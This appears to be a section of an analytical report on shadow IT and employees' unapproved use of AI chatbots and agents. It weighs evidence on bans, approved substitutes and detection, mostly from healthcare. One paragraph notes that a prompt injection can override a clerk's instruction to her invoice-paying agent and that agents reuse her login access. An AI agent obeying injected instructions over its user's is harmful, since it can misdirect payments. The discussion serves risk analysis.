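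Whether employees comply with a ban depends as much on the substitutes available as on the block itself. Among the Australian organisations, DeepSeek was the only AI tool that all of them blocked, following government advice. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues do not report how well staff complied, but the ban was easy to follow because Copilot or another chatbot could do much the same work. Banning one product uses up far less of the compliance budget than banning all of them. Even if staff did comply with the DeepSeek ban, it would be risky to infer that they would comply with a ban on every agent.

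### What happened to unapproved technology before agents

Employees were adopting unapproved software, a practice known as *shadow IT*, long before AI tools existed. Klotz and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* and grouped the causes of shadow IT into enablers (such as easily available software), motivators (such as a need that the IT department does not meet) and missing barriers. The third group implies that some employees use unapproved technology because nothing stopped them, which counts against the view that restriction only makes matters worse.

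According to Canale and Soulis, the review covered 107 studies and concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT. This is a reason to be careful with the Australian managers' statements that they had found no unapproved agents, although their organisations may well have had none.

Klotz and colleagues also distinguish shadow IT from technology that a department runs openly, with the IT department's agreement. The same spreadsheet program can move from the first category to the second once the IT department knows about it and can set conditions, even if its code stays the same.

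*Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau and colleagues, 2021) traces what organisations did with 27 unapproved systems after discovering them. The organisations phased out some, replaced others, and kept the rest under either the IT department or the business unit that had created them. Canale and Soulis cite this study to support their argument that detection has to come first.

The systems that continued are the most interesting for the displacement argument because they suggest that a move to unapproved technology need not be permanent, and that an employer may end up keeping something its rules had excluded. But all 27 systems had been discovered, so the study can't show how many others stayed hidden. Systems that served a whole department were probably easier to discover than a script on one person's laptop. An employee also has a reason to report her invoice tool if she expects the IT department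 to take it over and maintain it, but a reason to keep quiet if she expects to lose it.

### Before and after an approved tool arrives

The security company Netskope measured AI use in healthcare using anonymised data from its own platform. Over one year, use of personal AI applications fell from 82 to 32 per cent, while use of employer-managed tools rose from 12 to 56 per cent, according to TechTarget's *As genAI usage increases, health data exposure concerns rise*. The share of users who switched between personal and company accounts rose from 5 to 10 per cent.

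The three figures add up to 99 per cent at the start and 98 per cent at the end, so they may describe separate groups of people who used only personal tools, only managed ones, or both. If so, the share who used any personal tools fell from 87 to 42 per cent. On either reading, personal use fell by at least half, which is substantial evidence that approved tools are associated with falling personal use.

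This does not show that the approved tools caused the fall. Healthcare organisations were also blocking AI applications, and TechTarget reports no comparison with organisations that did neither. The percentage could also have fallen because more people started using AI. If the number of AI users doubled during the year, for example, those using personal tools could have gone from 87 out of 100 to 84 out of 200. Most new users would then have adopted the employer's tool, but hardly any existing users of personal tools would have switched.

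The rise in switching suggests that some people kept both accounts. Netskope attributes the switching to managed tools not yet matching the convenience and features that users expected. An employee might also switch for privacy or because her company account has a usage limit. In each case she has an approved tool and still exposes data through another one, which agrees with what the Australian managers reported.

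Aona AI, which sells software for controlling employees' use of AI, reports a smaller case. One unnamed customer blocked unwanted platforms and checked prompts to the permitted tools before employees could send them. In the 30 days after these controls took effect, prompts to unapproved tools fell from 446 to 32. Active unauthorised platforms fell from 7 to 2, and users the software classed as at risk fell from 13 to 4.

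So few people were involved that one heavy user going on holiday could account for much of the 93 per cent fall in prompts. Thirty days is also too short to tell whether people had found another route. If somebody had switched to using her phone, the software would probably have recorded an improvement. Because the customer introduced blocking and prompt checks together, the result can't show what either would have achieved alone. If anything, it is evidence that blocking works on the systems an employer monitors.

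### The healthcare system with an 89 per cent fall

The opinion article in TechRadar claims that approved tools cut unauthorised use by 89 per cent at one healthcare system. Its writer is a director of customer engagement at Resilience, which sells cyber insurance and risk services.

The claim can't be traced to a study, and the article gives no date, number of employees or method of measurement. "Use" could mean people, prompts, website visits or questionnaire answers. A fall from 1,000 users to 110 would be a major success, but the same fall in visits might reflect one department's new habits.

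Netskope's report on healthcare contains the same number, but as the share of data policy violations that involved regulated data, such as patient records. Nothing connects the two figures, or links the claim to Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group that did build an approved alternative. Its platform, AI Zone, lets staff use approved language models within the group's own network, according to TechTarget's *Managing shadow AI risks as healthcare embraces innovation*. The group's chief information officer, Jane Moran, described how the platform keeps data safe but gave no figures for unapproved use before and after it was introduced.

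A fall of 89 per cent is possible, given what Aona AI reported. It is well above the 52 to 61 per cent that Netskope's figures imply for healthcare as a whole, but a writer choosing one example would naturally choose one with a large fall. Until somebody publishes the details, the number should not affect decisions about bans.

An employer could produce better evidence at little cost by copying the restaurant study. It could take two similar departments, pick one at random to get an approved assistant in January, give the other the same assistant in April, and measure unapproved use in both throughout. If unapproved use fell in the first department between January and April but stayed level in the second, the assistant would be the likely reason.

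### Whether the findings carry over to agents

An agent can keep using access that an employee gave it in a single violation. When the clerk pastes a contract into a chatbot, she exposes only that contract and has to break the rule again to expose another. If she gives OpenClaw her login, it can use that login at every half-hourly check, of which there are 1,440 in a 30-day month. The tools she connects to an agent can use her access as well. Canale and Soulis quote a warning from the documentation for MCP, the standard for such connections, that a local server "runs with your user account permissions".

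This affects the compliance budget because the clerk loses time to a payment limit every day but has to install an agent only once. If the installation takes four hours and saves her 40 minutes of approvals a day, she recovers the time after six working days. Limits that constantly interrupt people should therefore lead more of them to switch to unapproved agents than equally strict limits that they meet once a month. No study has tested this with agents, and some people will never spend four hours installing software.

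The precautions employees devise for chatbots probably work less well with agents. If a clerk deletes the bank details from a contract before giving it to a chatbot, the chatbot cannot leak them. But if she tells her own agent never to pay a new account, a prompt injection may override that instruction. Running the agent on a separate computer with no access to company systems would protect her employer, but then the agent could not pay the invoices. Without a technical background, she may not realise that the instruction is much weaker than the other two precautions.

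The excuses may become more convincing with time. After an agent has handled invoices for a month without trouble, it seems that no one will be harmed, although a rare attack could still succeed in the second month. The Australian managers similarly often cited the lack of visible harm as a reason to tolerate unapproved chatbots. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that repeated minor breaches can become routine in this way before anyone has formally accepted the risk.

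Deterrence may work better for agents than for chatbots because agents can be easier to detect. Many agents store a list of the tools they can use in configuration files on the user's computer, and Canale and Soulis point out that these files show that an agent is installed even when it is not running. Suppose a clerk thinks she has a 1 per cent chance of getting caught with a chatbot on her phone and a 50 per cent chance with an agent on her work laptop. If she weights the penalty by her chance of getting caught, the same penalty would count fifty times as much for the agent. In the survey by D'Arcy and colleagues, however, the severity of punishment mattered more than its certainty, which is a reason to doubt that people reason this way.

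Because the agent is installed only once, the employer can also stop all its later runs by finding it and cancelling its access, whereas a clerk whose chatbot is blocked can open another the next day. The employer loses this advantage if she installs the agent on a home computer and connects it to her work email, unless the email system refuses the connection. Permission limits on the company's own systems can therefore restrict an unapproved agent too, even when nobody knows it exists.

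Violations are hardest to catch when detection depends on staff coming forward. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a survey of healthcare leaders by Paubox, an email security company. Nearly nine in ten said that security or compliance staff usually or always reviewed AI-written code that handled patient data, but seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling such data without the IT department's knowledge. A review can only cover code that somebody submits. Training had not solved the problem either, although 93 per cent of the leaders had trained at least some of their staff. Paubox recommends that developers test their tools only on synthetic data and that the tools enforce this rule, so that compliance no longer depends on anybody's patience or memory.
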